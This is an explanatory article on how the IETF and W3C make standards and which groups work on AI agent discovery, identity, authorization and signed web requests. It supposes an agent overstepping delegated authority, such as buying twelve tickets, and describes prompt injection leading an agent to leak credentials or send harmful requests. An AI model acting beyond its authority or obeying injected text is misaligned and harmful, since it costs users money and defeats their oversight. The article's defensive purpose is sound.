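# Internet standards bodies and safety norms for AI agents

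## How does a proposal become an Internet standard?

Internet standards bodies are organisations that write the shared technical rules by which computers exchange data. The two best known are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose protocols are used for email, the domain name system and encrypted connections, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the technologies that browsers and websites share. Since 2025, people have brought proposals about AI agents to both. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools or services to carry out a task, such as booking a journey. Most of the proposals cover how agents find each other, exchange messages and prove their identity. It is much less clear whether the same bodies could also settle how agents ought to behave, and the answer depends a good deal on how the bodies work.

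The IETF began in 1986 and has no members. Anyone can join a mailing list, post a document or register for one of the three week-long meetings each year, and the meeting fee is the only charge. The IETF counts more than 7,000 participants a year. All take part as individuals, even if their employers pay them to be there, so companies have no formal representation. Participants presumably still take their employers' interests into account.

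The IETF's written procedures go back to the 1990s, and a working group is now consolidating them. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026) covers the working groups, and *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) covers the stages a document passes through. Both were still drafts in July 2026, so the older rules remained formally in force. The IETF has more than 100 working groups, sorted into seven areas such as security. Each area has one or more directors. The directors and the IETF's chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves charters and standards.

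### From a draft to an RFC

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone posts a new version. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a typical example, proposes that automated programs sign their web requests so that a server can check who sent them. The IETF's page for the draft carries the usual notice that anyone may submit such a document and that it has no formal standing. A draft is an individual submission until a working group adopts it, and the file name usually shows its status. Meunier and Major's begins with "draft-meunier", whereas a working group's draft begins with "draft-ietf" followed by the group's name.

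If no existing group covers the subject, the proposers can ask an area director for a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, at an IETF meeting. Salz describes it as a place for "market research" and brainstorming. A topic normally gets one BoF, two in exceptional cases, and never three. Krishnan first requested a BoF on protocols between agents on 17 May 2026 (*Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026). It was approved on 11 June and held in Vienna on 23 July, nine and a half weeks after the request. The chairs took shows of hands, which the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) list as "Not binding", with consensus still to be confirmed on the mailing list.

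A good BoF does not guarantee a working group. Area directors also weigh whether the goals are specific and achievable, whether interest extends beyond a single vendor, and whether enough people will do the work. Salz says this takes at least four or five people in management roles, plus one or two dozen who attend and contribute. Directors must also consider whether the IETF can influence the technology or is only being asked to "bless" a design that others control. This is a practical concern for agent protocols because the Linux Foundation already hosts MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another.

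If the answers satisfy the directors, the prospective chair and an area director negotiate a charter. Salz calls the charter a contract between the group and the IETF. It specifies the problem, the approach and often a list of milestones. The IESG circulates the text for two review periods of at least a week each, then approves it, asks for changes or declines. A group must change its charter to extend its objectives later, so much of the argument about what a group will standardise happens before the group exists.

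Once the group exists, authors try to get it to adopt their drafts as its own work items. After adoption, the authors edit on the group's behalf, and the group decides what the text contains. Adoption commits the participants to working on the document, but they may still rewrite most of it or abandon it.

When the text looks finished, the chairs issue a working group last call, a request for any remaining objections from within the group. A document can go through more than one, and the draft by Salz and Bradner was on its third in July 2026, according to IETF slides from that month. The group then passes the document to the IESG, which issues a Last Call to the whole IETF. Anyone may comment during this period, which lasts at least two weeks for a working group's document and at least four for any other. The IESG can approve the document, send it back or change the status that the group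 asked for. After approval, the RFC Editor publishes the text with a number in the RFC series (short for "Request for Comments", a historical name).

The required waiting periods from proposed charter to approval add up to about six weeks. The rest of the time goes to reaching agreement, and Salz and Bradner give no limit for that. They write that the process deliberately gives up speed to get more genuine technical agreement.

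Only some documents published as RFCs are standards; others have labels such as Informational or Experimental. A specification enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard, which must be stable and well reviewed but usually doesn't need to have been implemented. To become an Internet Standard, the higher level, it must spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard, have at least two independent implementations that work together, and be widely deployed. A separate label, Best Current Practice, covers operational advice and statements of principle, which go through the same reviews but in a single stage.

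### Rough consensus

At each of these points the IETF decides by rough consensus. It has no members, so it could hardly hold a vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of the process. The chair of a group looks for objections that nobody has answered. Participants must consider every objection properly and give reasons for their response, but they don't have to change the proposal to satisfy it. If the group has understood a real shortcoming and concluded that fixing it isn't worth the drawbacks, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

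Two of Resnick's cases show that rough consensus depends on whether objections have been addressed, not on how many people support a proposal. In one, a hundred people declare a protocol ready, while a few point out that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no consensus. In the other, five experts have considered a colleague's case for a more elegant algorithm and explained why they will stay with the well-tested one. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and receives none. Resnick argues that the chair may still find rough consensus for the five experts' choice, though it is "rough in the extreme".

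Chairs sometimes gauge opinion in a room, traditionally by asking each side to hum. They are supposed to use the hum to decide where to begin the discussion, not to end it. Resnick also rejects apparent agreement reached when an objector gives up from exhaustion or when two people each drop a valid objection in exchange for the other's silence, because both leave a technical problem in the document.

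This process relies heavily on the chair's judgement. A participant who disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to the area director, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate oversight committee. The IETF also doesn't always follow the method in practice, and Resnick wrote the document because its decisions increasingly looked like votes. The method suits questions that engineering evidence can settle, such as whether a proposal will congest the network. An objection that an agent ought to refuse an instruction is harder to test, so the chair has less evidence for deciding whether the group has dealt with it.

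### What MUST means, and to whom

In *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, Bradner (1997) defined a small set of words that have fixed meanings in RFCs, but only when written in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to depart from an item in particular circumstances, but that an implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks an item as truly optional, but a product that includes the option has to work with one that leaves it out, and vice versa. Bradner also told authors to use these words sparingly, and the limits he set on MUST are relevant to whether it could ever govern an agent's conduct.

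A MUST is an absolute requirement only for those who have chosen to follow the specification. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for those who want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. The IETF also says it does not "control, or even patrol" the Internet. It has no inspectors and levies no fines. A company that ignores an RFC breaks no law unless a legislature or contract has separately made that RFC binding.

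This weakness hardly matters for most protocols. A mail server that formats messages in its own way cannot deliver mail, and the people running it find out within minutes. The benefit Alvestrand claims for a standard is that products from different makers work together. When a departure from the standard breaks nothing visible, operators don't face this pressure to follow it.

### The W3C's route

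The W3C is a consortium whose member organisations each have a representative on its Advisory Committee. Its working groups draw on members' representatives, W3C staff and invited experts. However, anyone with a free account can join a community group, and a handful of people can start one. The W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* began with a proposal on 8 May 2025 that listed five supporters, including the proposer. Its scope includes ways for agents to discover one another and a model of agent identity. According to the announcement, the W3C's hosting of the group does not imply endorsement.

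A community group can publish reports, but these have had no formal review, and the W3C forbids anyone to cite them as W3C standards. For a report to go further, W3C staff and members must agree on a charter for a working group, which may then draw on the report. The working group publishes a series of Working Drafts, which need not have the full agreement of its participants. To publish a Candidate Recommendation, the group must reach consensus and obtain wide review, and its members commit to license any relevant patents royalty-free. The final document is the Recommendation, the only one of these that the W3C counts as a web standard.

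According to Daoust's *Process 2025* (2025), a working group can publish new Working Drafts on its own, but it needs approval from W3C staff to move to Candidate Recommendation, and both staff approval and a review by the Advisory Committee to move to Recommendation. In August 2025, the W3C removed a stage between these two, the Proposed Recommendation, to cut administrative steps (W3C, 2025). The W3C also considers evidence from working software. CADE Project's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation* reports that WebTransport, an interface for fast two-way connections between browsers and servers, can become a Recommendation once two independent browsers support all its required features and work together.

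The two bodies differ most at the end of the process. In the IETF, a committee of engineers who serve as individuals makes the final decision, while in the W3C, organisations that pay for membership review the result. An author can publish a document on either body's website, but that alone does not make it a standard.

### What an agent has to prove

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy her a train ticket to Lyon for no more than €120. The railway's server receives a request from a program it has never dealt with. The agent's identity is an identifier that distinguishes it from other agents, perhaps a name that includes the company running it. Authentication means checking that the identifier belongs to the program making the request. Authorization determines what the agent may do, such as buy one ticket with Ana's card but not cancel her season pass. Delegation is Ana giving the agent that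 limited authority. If twelve tickets turn up in her account the next morning, accountability means being able to establish which agent bought them, on whose behalf, and who is responsible.

Verifying an agent's identity is separate from checking that it is authorized to act and that it acts correctly. An agent can prove who it is without having the right to buy anything, and one that is authorized to buy a ticket can still buy it for the wrong day.

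A digital signature is a piece of data that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Meunier and Major's proposal applies digital signatures to web requests.

A signature alone proves only that the signer holds a key, not whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Browsers check a bank's certificate whenever they open a secure connection to the bank. A certificate and its secret key together are a common form of credential, which is data that lets an agent prove cryptographically that an identifier belongs to it.

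An access token is a string that a server issues under OAuth, the IETF's authorization framework. It specifies what its holder may do, for whom and until when. Ana's agent would send the token with its request, and the railway would check it before selling the ticket.

### Three things called norms

People use the word "norm" for quite different products of a standards process. In the railway example, one is the message format, which covers details such as where the signature goes in the request and in what order the server reads the fields. The IETF specializes in this kind of norm. Salz and Bradner define a technical specification as a description of "a protocol, service, procedure, convention, or format". If the agent gets the format wrong, the railway's server rejects the request.

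The Best Current Practice label exists for guidance such as security practices, for example issuing tokens that expire within minutes. A railway whose tokens last for a year will still sell tickets, and may not notice a problem until a thief uses one of those tokens. Salz and Bradner justify the label on the grounds that many organisations with different goals and rules run parts of the Internet, and their users depend on them to follow some common guidelines.

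The remaining sense is an expectation about conduct. Ana would want the agent to ask before it buys a ticket she cannot return, and to stop when she tells it to. The request to buy that ticket may have a valid signature, a valid token and the correct format, and follow the best security practice, but still be one she would never have approved. An agent safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, limit or supervise agents so that the agents do not cause harm. It can draw on security practices, but much of what people want from it concerns conduct.

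The IETF's mission does not plainly exclude standards for conduct. Alvestrand includes "system behaviour" among the things a standard may specify, and writes that neither the Internet nor the IETF is "value-neutral". He also holds that the IETF should not take the lead where it lacks the competence to make technically sound standards and cannot gather it. Its participants know a great deal about signatures and tokens, but how a language model learns, or fails to learn, to ask before spending someone's money is a different field. It is unclear how far bodies built to agree on message formats and security practices can also supply norms of conduct for AI agents.

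## Which IETF and W3C groups work on AI agents?

Work on AI agents at the IETF began in side meetings, which participants organise themselves outside the official programme. One at IETF 124, in Montreal in November 2025, drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). By early 2026 there were so many side meetings, often at the same time as official sessions, that participants found it hard to follow them all. Over the following year the work split into narrower topics, such as how agents find each other, communicate and prove who they are. The IESG has approved some of the resulting charters, and others are only proposals. The charters' lists of exclusions show that, together, the groups cover little of an agent's conduct.

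### CATALIST

The IETF first tried to bring the efforts together at CATALIST, a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session held at IETF 125 in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. Farrel (2026), in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, proposed the session only for sharing information, not for forming a working group, choosing between competing proposals or defining a protocol. Farrel also excluded the use of AI to run networks and the tuning of networks for AI workloads.

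Six teams had ten minutes each to present. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) outlined a plan for sessions between agents, calls to services, access tokens with limited powers and a "human in the loop". The plan later became the agentproto proposal. The other presentations covered discovery, network architecture, requirements for agent networks, secure collaboration between agents and communication across domains.

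The IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (2026) records the discussion that followed. Linda Dunbar asked how an agent differs from an ordinary application. Ted Hardie wanted to define the new applications by their effect on the network, whether or not they contain AI. Eric Rescorla objected that MCP can already show which agents a known domain name offers, and Balazs Nemethi replied that a client must first know the exact address of the MCP server. David Schinazi thought the IETF was good at working on specific problems but not at paradigm shifts. Several others preferred to send tasks to existing working groups, and Xing Zhao opposed putting all the AI work in one place.

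Farrel's tentative list of topics included a talk on trust and authentication between agents, but the final agenda did not. Usama Sardar complained about this at the start, and the chairs encouraged presenters to bring up security themselves. Near the end, Roberta Robert asked where in the IETF the security work on agents would happen, and the notes record no answer.

In a closing poll, 100 people wanted the IETF to have a continuing coordination activity for communication between agents, 43 did not and 11 had no opinion. Four months later, IETF 126 in Vienna had separate birds-of-a-feather (BoF) sessions on discovery (DAWN), communication (agentproto) and secure collaboration (DMSC).

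### The agentproto proposal

The attendance list for the IETF's agentproto BoF on 23 July 2026 has 368 names. Krishnan's request listed nine proponents, most of them from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Their draft charter appears in the session slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (IETF, 2026).

Its main deliverable was a session protocol. A session is a lasting exchange in which the parties keep track of what has already happened. The proponents gave the example of a user who asks an agent to book a business trip, then decides to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. By then several agents may be at work, one perhaps in the middle of a large file transfer, and the cancellation has to reach the right agents ahead of everything else. HTTP treats each request separately, so it has no session to cancel. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot give one stream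 priority or close only part of an exchange.

The proposed protocol would carry voice, chat and tool call results together, and recover from network and server failures. It would run over newer transport protocols such as QUIC, and MCP and A2A could use it.

The other standards-track deliverable was a framework that would identify the building blocks of agent communication and describe how they fit together. This deliverable came closer to controlling agents' conduct. It was to cover access tokens limited to specific operations, privileges that change with the context, and a way to request confirmation before an agent acts. The new group would not have designed most of these mechanisms itself, because the charter left any changes to OAuth to the OAuth group and any new form of agent identity to WIMSE, the IETF's group on the identity of running software. The charter also listed informational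 documents on use cases, gaps and requirements.

The draft charter excluded discovery, the design of AI models, user interfaces and the "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics". It also excluded "behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating, but it allowed the group to limit the harm from a hallucination by having the user confirm an action through the protocol. In the railway example, the group could have standardised a message that asks Ana to approve a ticket she can't return, but not how the agent works out that the ticket needs her approval.

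### What the room objected to

Some participants doubted that there was a new protocol problem. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a matter for applications and asked for an example of a similar session layer in a simpler setting. Mark Nottingham asked why the programs at each end couldn't manage the context themselves. The proposal seemed to George Fletcher to be about tying different transports together, which is not specific to AI.

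Hardie thought the problem was real but "session" was the wrong word. Earlier protocols, such as those for Internet calls, mostly set up a connection between two endpoints. With agents, the context has to follow a task across devices and organisations that may not trust one another. Hardie proposed a charter for a protocol to set up and manage this movement of context, with the framework written first. Brian Trammell wanted the group to find the smallest set of functions that agents need and existing protocols lack.

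Stephen Farrell was more sceptical, arguing that agents would have to pass very complicated authorization information to one another and that nobody had shown they could do so safely. Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for others to produce a working demonstration, after which the IETF could fill the gaps. Eliot Lear also thought frameworks were risky and recalled one that had arguably never been deployed.

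The developers of MCP and A2A, whose protocols were supposed to use the new layer, had their own reasons to hesitate. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next MCP specification would remove sessions from the protocol. Santosh Pallagatti said that both projects already handled sessions and context at scale, and asked why they would rebuild on an IETF protocol. However, Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had submitted a change to the charter, which Liu took as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

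The IETF's draft minutes record only one objection to excluding behavioural security. Altanai Bisht did not expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry audit signals so that applications could detect misuse such as fake calls. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out a related gap. Credentials expire and sessions end, so an audit trail is of little use unless it leads to a lasting owner, and the charter did not make anyone responsible for providing that link.

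### The shows of hands

The chairs put seven prepared questions to the room and added an eighth, about implementation, during the session.

| Question, shortened | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
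| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group, though a similar share thought its scope was wrong. These results are compatible because the question about forming a group left room to revise the charter. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, cautioned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete".

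The vote on scope is weak evidence that people wanted the group to deal with agents' behaviour. Most of the recorded criticism was that the scope should be smaller or clearer, and some of it was about the framework, the part of the plan most closely related to behaviour. The last two rows suggest a more ordinary difficulty, since more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement them.

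The IESG decides whether to charter the agentproto working group, and the participants' show of hands was not binding. The outcome was a promise of a new mailing list where participants would revise the scope. Hayes, on the news site Forkast, incorrectly reported that participants "voted 154-51 to charter the agentproto working group".

The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* group was probably still a proposal in early December 2026, as no approved charter has been found. Before the Vienna meeting, its page listed it as a BoF, "Not chartered yet". The DAWN charter, which the IESG approved in October, names agentproto as an example of a group to coordinate with, but a charter can refer to a group that is still forming. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes sessions on agent identity, delegation and traceability at IETF 127,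 held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. It does not mention agentproto, but its subject is identity, so Flanagan had no particular reason to mention the group.

### DAWN and the narrowing of discovery

DAWN got further with a smaller task. According to Forkast, its BoF took place in Vienna on 21 July, two days before agentproto's, and its proponents included Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia, Deutsche Telekom and Infoblox. Hayes (2026) reported in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the session ended without an adopted charter, although participants had already written a dozen drafts. The BoF's chairs then revised the charter text with people on the mailing list.

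In late August the IESG considered whether the charter was ready for outside review. Three members were in favour, three had no objection, and Roman Danyliw entered a block on 31 August, according to the ballot kept with the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The charter had enough support to pass but could not go forward until the IESG resolved the block.

Danyliw complained that the text did not limit anything. It described discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between organisations, and Danyliw asked how that differed from the whole Internet. It excluded everything beyond "minimum discovery information" but gave only examples of what that information might be. It also said the group would "consider" the confidentiality and integrity of the data, and Danyliw asked whether that wording allowed the group to ignore them.

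The IETF approved a tighter charter on 22 October, about three months after the BoF. The group must now provide integrity for all discovery information, so that a recipient can detect whether anyone has altered it. That requirement no longer includes confidentiality, and the charter instead refers to existing protocols for any privacy the work needs. It also gives an example for each setting: all the agents in a shop, all those an employer makes available to staff, or all those an organisation offers to its customers or members. The minimum information includes the type of agent, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers.

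DAWN will write at least one standards-track protocol for obtaining this information, and will consider building it on the domain name system. It will also write informational documents on use cases and architecture. The charter rules out open-ended search, ranking, and choosing an agent by its capabilities or the user's intent. It also excludes full catalogues of capabilities, indexing across the wider Internet, and any communication after the initial discovery.

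DAWN also excludes managing agents' identities and methods for evaluating trust beyond the secure exchange of discovery data, and these two exclusions matter more for safety. Ana's agent could use DAWN to learn that the railway runs a booking agent, where to reach it and which protocol to use, and could detect whether someone had tampered with the answer. But DAWN would give it no way to judge whether the booking agent can be trusted with Ana's card number.

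These limits apply to the group's "initial phase", and the charter allows a later charter or another group to take up the excluded subjects. The limits also helped win support. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, welcomed them because they kept DAWN to discovery and left identity and authorization to others.

### Where the excluded subjects go

Other IETF groups handle identity and authorization. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) works on how running programs prove their identity to one another across systems. In August, Eckel noted that it was adopting a draft on agent authentication and authorization, now called the AIMS draft. The OAuth group maintains the framework behind access tokens. At the Vienna BoF, Suresh Krishnan said that the OAuth group should also settle what an agent is authorized to do and how systems communicate that policy.

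According to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Web Bot Auth works on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. AIPREF is writing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration) explores an architecture in which different kinds of agents could work together securely. It has a mailing list and held a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session in Vienna that was not meant to form a working group.

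Work on accountability has started more slowly. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a BoF on how to audit agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, before the Vienna meeting, but Flanagan lists an AUDIT BoF among the sessions at the November meeting in San Francisco.

Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF's and the W3C's AI work than one might expect. Within the IETF, this is partly because groups' charters often leave subjects to other groups. That works when another group is ready to take them on, as WIMSE and OAuth are. The agentproto draft excluded agents' behaviour and decision-making but did not name another group to cover them.

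### The W3C's community groups

The W3C's agent work is meant to cover much more but has less formal weight. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group, chaired by Gaowei Chang and Song Xu, plans to address discovery and identity, and to define how agents exchange their intentions, negotiate roles, and form or dissolve collaborations. The group's W3C page also includes encryption and standard descriptions of an agent's capabilities, goals and internal states. DAWN excludes much of this material, and the W3C page lists no exclusions.

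Chang (2025) reports that the group met to discuss ways to strengthen trust in running software, and whether agents that use A2A could rely on OpenID Federation, a system in which organisations vouch for one another's services. The group was small for most of its history. According to the W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives*, its list carried between 4 and 20 messages a month until September 2026, then 132 in October and 74 in November. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that a specification is closer.

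The Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group started on 24 April 2026. Its founders wanted organisations with no prior agreement to be able to check who controls an agent and what it may do before dealing with it. The launch notice (W3C, 2026) proposes a credential format built on Verifiable Credentials, an existing W3C standard for digitally signed claims. It also proposes a way to look up an agent's identity, rules for revoking credentials, and levels of trust with the checks each level requires. This work would cover part of what DAWN leaves out, though the group had no chair at launch.

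In 2025, the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group took up WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft that would let a web page offer functions to an agent running in the browser.

### What has reached the standards track

Very little of this work has reached the standards track. DAWN may write a standards-track protocol but began only in October. The AIMS draft started as an individual submission and is now a working group document, but it is still an Internet-Draft. The W3C efforts described here are all in community groups, so none has produced a standard. For now, agents depend on standards written for other software, such as OAuth 2.0, a Proposed Standard since 2012.

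| Group | Status in early December 2026 | Scope | Excluded, or left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentproto (IETF) | BoF held in July 2026; no approved charter known | Sessions between agents, tools and users; a framework for agent protocols | Agent behaviour and decision-making, model design, behavioural security, discovery, user interfaces |
| DAWN (IETF) | Working group since 22 October 2026 | Finding an agent and its minimum public details | Identity management, trust evaluation, ranking, capability catalogues, Internet-wide search |
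| WIMSE (IETF) | Working group | Identity of running software, including agents | Delegation mechanisms, left to OAuth |
| OAuth (IETF) | Working group | Limited access for programs that act for a user or organisation | New forms of agent identity, left to WIMSE |
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Working group | Authentication of automated visitors to websites | Preferences about the use of content, left to AIPREF |
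| AIPREF (IETF) | Working group | Publishers' preferences about AI use of their content | Enforcement, authentication of crawlers, checks on compliance |
| DMSC (IETF) | Mailing list; BoF held in July 2026 | Architecture for secure collaboration between agents | No charter |
| AUDIT (IETF) | BoF held in November 2026 | Tracing of agents' actions and delegated authority | No approved charter known |
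| AI Agent Protocol (W3C) | Community group since May 2025 | Discovery, communication, identity and descriptions of agents | None listed |
| Agent Identity Registry Protocol (W3C) | Community group since April 2026 | Agent credentials, identity lookup, trust levels, revocation | None listed |

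## How can a service tell which agent it is dealing with?

The WIMSE and Web Bot Auth groups have each adopted a draft on how agents identify themselves, and the two drafts suit different situations. A bank that runs agents on its own computers can give each one an identity at startup and set which identities its other systems accept. The railway in Ana's case can't do this in advance, because the request comes from an unfamiliar program that belongs to a company the railway may never have heard of.

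### The AIMS draft: an agent as a workload

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program that does a job, such as a payment service or a nightly backup. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The paper explains how to combine existing standards and unfinished drafts, mainly from WIMSE and OAuth, with SPIFFE, a widely deployed system that gives programs identities inside an organisation's data centres and cloud accounts. It defines no new protocol. WIMSE's adopted version had replaced this July text by 9 September 2026 and may differ from it.

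AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System. It is a conceptual model with six layers, each of which relies on the ones beneath it.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name for the agent |
| Credentials | Data that ties the name to a cryptographic key |
| Provisioning | A way to issue and renew the credentials while the agent runs |
| Authentication | A way for the agent to prove its name to others |
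| Authorization | Decisions about what the agent may use |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | Records of what happened, and changes to access when something goes wrong |

Policy and compliance apply across all six layers. The policy is the system's settings, and compliance means checking the agent's recorded behaviour against them. The draft leaves the content of both to each organisation.

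Every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. It is an address-like string, such as "spiffe://agents.example/booking/4821", that is unique within a trust domain (a set of systems under one authority). The string must stay the same for as long as the workload's identity lasts, because permissions and audit records depend on it. The draft's diagram shows the language model outside the workload, as a service that the agent calls. The identifier therefore names the program around the model, and a company could presumably switch models without changing the identifier.

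Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential. WIMSE defines a certificate for encrypted connections and a Workload Identity Token, which is a small signed file. Both credentials tie the identifier to a key that the agent controls. A credential must carry an expiry time and should be short-lived, so a thief has little time to use it.

Many developers instead give an agent a static API key, a long string that works much like a password. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern. The key works for anyone who copies it, does not identify who is using it, usually lasts a long time and is awkward to replace. The JWT-SVID, one of the SPIFFE credentials they accept, also works for anyone who copies it, but it identifies the workload and soon expires.

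The provisioning system assesses the agent's "posture" before issuing a credential. It may look at where the agent is running, whether its software matches an approved version, or evidence from security hardware. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier goes into it and how long it lasts. The system can check again at each renewal, so an agent might lose its identity within hours or minutes of an attacker altering its code. But the draft doesn't require any particular check, and checking the code reveals little about how the model will respond to a misleading web page.

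The draft includes one rule for that case. The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in text that the model reads) could cause it to disclose them. The surrounding program attaches the credentials to requests instead. This protects the credentials, but an attacker who has injected instructions may still get the program to send a harmful request with a valid credential.

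An agent can prove its identity with mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates, whereas ordinarily only the server does. But a proxy or load balancer between them often ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the final server no longer sees the agent's certificate. The agent can instead sign each message, either by attaching a WIMSE Proof Token, a short-lived token that it signs with its own key and that specifies the intended recipient, or by signing parts of the web request itself. Signed messages can still be verified after passing through a proxy, but someone who copies one may be able to send it again, so recipients have to limit where and for how long they accept it.

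*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) reports that in practice agents on hosting platforms don't get their own credentials. Customers create an agent for a single channel or code repository, and whoever creates it usually has no authority to set up access at the other services it will use. All the customer's agents end up sharing one credential, so those services can't tell which agent did what. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform vouch for its agents. An administrator at the customer tells each outside service once to trust the platform's signing address for that customer. The platform then signs a short statement whenever an agent needs access, and the service accepts new agents without registering them.

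In Carleton's example, the statement gives the agent's permanent identifier, display name ("Support Triage Agent"), group and role, and the service the statement is intended for. It expires after five minutes, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. This would restore a separate identity for each agent, but it makes the platform the root of trust, and again anyone who holds the statement can use it. Carleton describes the draft as exploratory, and many of its sections are still placeholders.

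### One signed request

A public website can't run posture checks on a stranger's agent. According to the IETF's minutes of the July 2025 session that led to Web Bot Auth, sites mostly recognised bots by their User-Agent header, their IP address, or the domain name registered for that address. Anyone can put any name in a User-Agent header. IP addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company.

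Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, use signatures instead. This document merges their earlier architecture draft with a companion on publishing keys, and Meunier and Major's text became a working group document on 1 September 2026. Suppose Ana's agent, run by a company at agents.example, asks the railway for trains to Lyon. The request might look like this, with the long values shortened and one header split over three lines:

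```
GET /trains/lyon HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5Bj...:
```

The label "sig1" links the three signature headers. Signature-Agent gives the address where the railway can find the agent's public keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, which are the railway's host name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent address. It also gives the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, in seconds since 1970. This signature is valid for five minutes, and the draft recommends no more than 24 hours. The "keyid" is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the public key, and the tag marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. The Signature header contains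 the signature.

To produce the signature, the agent writes each covered part and its value on a separate line, adds the parameters from Signature-Input, and signs the resulting text, M. With Ed25519, one of the algorithms in the draft's test examples, the private key amounts to a large secret number *a*. The public key is A = *a*B, where B is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The agent derives a fresh secret number *r* and computes R = *r*B and S = *r* + *ka*, where *k* is a hash of R, A and M (S is reduced modulo a fixed prime). The signature is the pair R and S. The server computes *k* and checks that SB = R + *k*A, which holds because SB = *r*B + *ka*B. Cryptographers know of no practical way to produce a matching S without *a*.

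The railway's server has several things to check:

1. It parses the three headers, and may answer with a "400 Bad Request" error if it can't. It may ignore signatures that have a different tag.
2. It finds the Signature-Agent entry with the label "sig1" and confirms that the signature covers it. Otherwise someone could have swapped the address on the way.
3. It looks in its store for a key filed under both that address and that keyid. If it has none, it may fetch the key directory, a public file at "/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory" on agents.example. The directory must arrive over HTTPS with a "200 OK" status, and the server must not follow redirects. It should also cap the file's size and refuse addresses inside its own network, because a hostile client could have chosen the address.
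4. It selects the key whose hash matches the keyid.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
6. It compares the current time with the start and end times. It may also ask for a nonce, a value meant for one use, and reject requests that repeat it.

In the third step, the server has to file keys under the address as well as the keyid. An attacker could publish a key at attacker.example, make an honest request so that the server stores it, and then send another request that names agents.example. A server that searched by keyid alone would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to Ana's company. The company could not stop this by changing its own directory, because the server would never fetch it.

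The server should also distinguish a bad signature from one it could not check. If agents.example is offline, the request is only unverified, and the server must keep any keys it has stored. Otherwise an outage at one company would invalidate its agents everywhere.

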